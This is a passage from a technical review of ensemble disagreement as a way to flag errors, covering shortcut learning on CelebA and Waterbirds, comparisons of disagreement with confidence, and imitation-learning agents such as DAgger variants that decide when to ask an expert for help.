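Selecting photographs by disagreement found more minority examples than random selection would in every case, but by very different amounts. Blond men made up 1% of the held-out CelebA photographs. They made up 13% of those selected by switching off units, but only 2% of those selected using the earlier checkpoint. At 2%, a system that asks for help would ask about 49 other people for every blond man. Even the largest selection tried, 500 photographs, would then have included only about ten of the roughly 90 blond men in the held-out set of 9,934.

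Adjusting the last layer on the examples chosen with the earlier checkpoint raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 67.2%, for a network trained with balanced classes, to 83.9%. But adjusting it on random examples raised accuracy to 80.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding blond men. LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge that the balance of groups does not fully explain their results. The shares in the table are therefore better evidence about disagreement than the accuracies are.

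They also proved, in a simplified model, that disagreement is higher on minority examples. The two networks compute the same features but give them different weights in the last layer, and the total weight on the shortcut and the intended feature is the same in both. Take the linear example, in which the shortcut has size 2 and the intended feature has size 1. Suppose the ordinary network gives them weights of 3 and 1.5, and the regularised one gives them 2 and 2.5. The logits for the true label are then:

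| | Ordinary network | Regularised network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority example | $6 + 1.5 = 7.5$ | $4 + 2.5 = 6.5$ | 1 |
| Minority example | $-6 + 1.5 = -4.5$ | $-4 + 2.5 = -1.5$ | 3 |

Moving weight from the shortcut to the intended feature changes the logit in two ways, which partly cancel on a majority example and add up on a minority example. This holds whichever network relies more on the shortcut. That matters in CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the earlier checkpoint was the better of the two.

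The difference is proportional to the gap between the two networks' weights on the shortcut. In the linear example, members that vary only in their random seed have almost the same weights, so they barely disagree on minority examples. The regularised network helps because it systematically changes the reliance on the shortcut. LaBonte and colleagues expect the method to do worse under complete correlation, where the training data contains no minority examples and both networks may rely entirely on the shortcut. In their tests, they also chose settings using a small validation set with known groups.

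### Disagreement compared with confidence

Even when disagreement identifies errors, it may add little information beyond the ensemble's average confidence, which is already available. Abe and colleagues found that ordinary members disagree more on unfamiliar images only because each member is less certain there. They measured disagreement as the variance between members' predictions, and a single prediction's uncertainty as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0 when one label has probability 1. In ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, any extra disagreement that average uncertainty did not explain was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

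With squared error, the variance between members equals the amount by which averaging their predictions reduces the average member's error. On individual images, this reduction was closely related to the improvement from replacing one network with a larger one. Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble therefore seems to mark images that a better network would predict more accurately, and most of this information is already in the members' own confidence.

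Members trained to disagree could break this relationship. If a head that relies on the background gives "landbird" a probability of 0.98 and a head that relies on the bird gives it 0.02, the average uncertainty of the heads is only 0.04, but the variance between them is 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5. An ordinary ensemble with such confident members would show almost no variance. Abe and colleagues did not train members to disagree, so their result does not test whether D-BAT and DivDis solve the problem it describes.

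*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) reports simulations that are less favourable to disagreement. Reviewers could check only 10% of a classifier's decisions, ranked either by the entropy of the averaged prediction or by disagreement alone. The simulations covered 40 combinations of ensemble size and noise, each repeated 200 times. Ranking by disagreement caught fewer errors every time, by between 13 and 65 percentage points.

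Part of the reason is that the entropy of the average prediction is the members' own uncertainty plus their disagreement, so ranking by disagreement discards the first part. The other part is that, in the simulation, the ensemble's errors come mainly from a disturbance shared by all members, which does not affect the spread of their logits. Each member's logit is the right answer plus this shared disturbance plus noise of its own. The spread helps to identify inputs with noisier members, but averaging many members removes most of their individual noise.

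For a classifier that averages logits, Bernardino and Aparicio proved that knowing whether an input is a noisy one can change its estimated probability of error by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2},$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$ are the standard deviations of the members' own noise on noisy and ordinary inputs, $s$ is that of the shared disturbance, and $M$ is the number of members. With their main settings and noise three times as large on the noisy inputs, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members and 1.3 points for fifty. Adding members makes noisy inputs easier to recognise but makes recognising them less useful.

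The simulation did not include trained networks, and its errors differ from shortcut errors. In the simulation, the shared disturbance usually causes an error by pushing a prediction just past the midpoint, so the ensemble is unsure and entropy is high. With shortcut errors, when every member follows the background, they are all confidently wrong, and entropy and disagreement are both low. When one head follows the background and another follows the bird, both scores are high. The choice between the scores then depends mainly on ambiguous images. Two heads that both give even odds have an entropy of 1 bit and no disagreement, so ranking by entropy would place a blurred photograph level with one on which the heads confidently contradict each other. Reviewing the blurred photograph is useful only if the reviewer can identify the bird.

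In trained networks, too, confidence tends to work better than disagreement when the ensemble members are ordinary. In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, graded disagreement in an ordinary ensemble scored 0.59 on both iNaturalist and OpenImages, while average confidence scored 0.96 and 0.91. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that predict quantities and a range around each one. On 18 of 20 datasets, disagreement among five networks was worse than the width of the ensemble's own range at identifying which predictions to withhold. A component trained together with the predictor to decide when to abstain did better than disagreement on all 20.

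Disagreement between models can identify wrong estimates better than the entropy of their combined prediction when the correct prediction is itself spread across several answers. *Wrong Together* (2026) found this with groups of language models that simulate how people in different countries would answer survey questions. People give varied answers to such questions, so a widely spread prediction need not be a mistake.

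In the same experiment, disagreement identified wrong estimates better when the models estimated contrasts than when they estimated the levels themselves. The chance that a random wrong estimate had more disagreement than a random valid one was 0.87 for contrasts and 0.71 for levels. A bias that all the models share can cancel out of a contrast but not out of a level. To check for such a bias, the researchers estimated each question's average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, while subtracting a correction taken from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. Much of the error was therefore consistent across countries, and disagreement between the models did not reveal it.

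### Agents that ask an expert

Robotics researchers have used ensemble disagreement to decide when an agent should ask for help. In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. The DAgger algorithm lets the agent act, has the expert label the right action in every situation the agent reaches, and retrains the agent on the enlarged dataset. This takes a lot of the expert's time, so later methods request labels for only some of these situations.

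*EnsembleDAgger* (2018) trains several networks and uses the variance of their proposed actions to measure uncertainty. It outperformed earlier variants of DAgger at balancing a pendulum and also worked on a simulated running robot. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the agent acts for itself only if the networks' proposals are close together and their average is close to the expert's action. The second condition can catch a mistake that all the networks share. But it requires the expert to supply an action at every step, which *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) criticises. Removing the expert from the check saves the expert's time but leaves the agent dependent on disagreement between the networks.

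Other methods add a separate estimate of risk. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) triggers a request for help when its ensemble disagrees or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. That estimate could help after the members make the same mistake, if it does not rely on the same shortcut. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) learned a threshold on a measure of model uncertainty to predict where a driving agent would perform badly, and tested it in simulation and on a real car.

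*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) used disagreement alone to choose which situations to ask the expert about. It simulated an ensemble by running one network many times with random units switched off, and selected the situations where the outputs varied most. In a car-racing game, asking about 20% of situations produced a successful driver in all five runs, compared with two of five with random choice. At 40%, random choice did just as well. On the simulated running robot, asking about 10% of situations matched DAgger.

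Haridas and colleagues also observed the kind of failure we would expect from shared errors. The agent sometimes made a confident wrong prediction, so it did not ask, failed, and learned nothing that would make it ask next time. When they started with no training data, 30 of the 50 rounds ended in failures that looked alike. They suspect this cycle was the cause and conclude that the method needs some independence between its predictors. An unflagged shortcut error in a classifier is one wrong answer, but here it also keeps the correction out of the training data.

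None of these tests planted a shortcut. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) did, but with a single agent instead of an ensemble. In the game CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so going right worked as a shortcut for getting the coin. During testing, the coin was in a random place, and the agent could hand control to a second agent trained in the test levels.

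The agent first asked when its choice of action was uncertain, according to one of five measures of uncertainty. All five did better than never asking but worse than asking at random moments. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. A detector of unusual situations that used the agent's internal features did only about as well as random asking.

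To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers in the test levels to decide when to ask. A controller given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't visible. A controller given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and had learned to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin.

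CoinRun is a harder case than Waterbirds, where an ordinary network can represent the bird well even when its answer follows the background. The CoinRun agent's features don't represent the coin, so adding more heads to them would not help. Diversification would have to change the features too, for example by training whole networks to disagree on unlabelled screens with the coin in new places.

That experiment would combine the two largely separate lines of work. EnsembleDAgger trains every network with the same loss, DADAgger takes its ensemble from one network, and Trinh and colleagues used one agent. Few studies, if any, appear to have tested an agent that asks for help based on ensemble members trained to disagree. Such an agent would also need to catch a larger share of misleading cases than a classifier would. If a task contained ten misleading situations and the agent had to ask for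 help in all of them, an 80% chance of catching each would let it complete the task only 11% of the time, assuming independent misses. A 95% chance would raise that to 60%.
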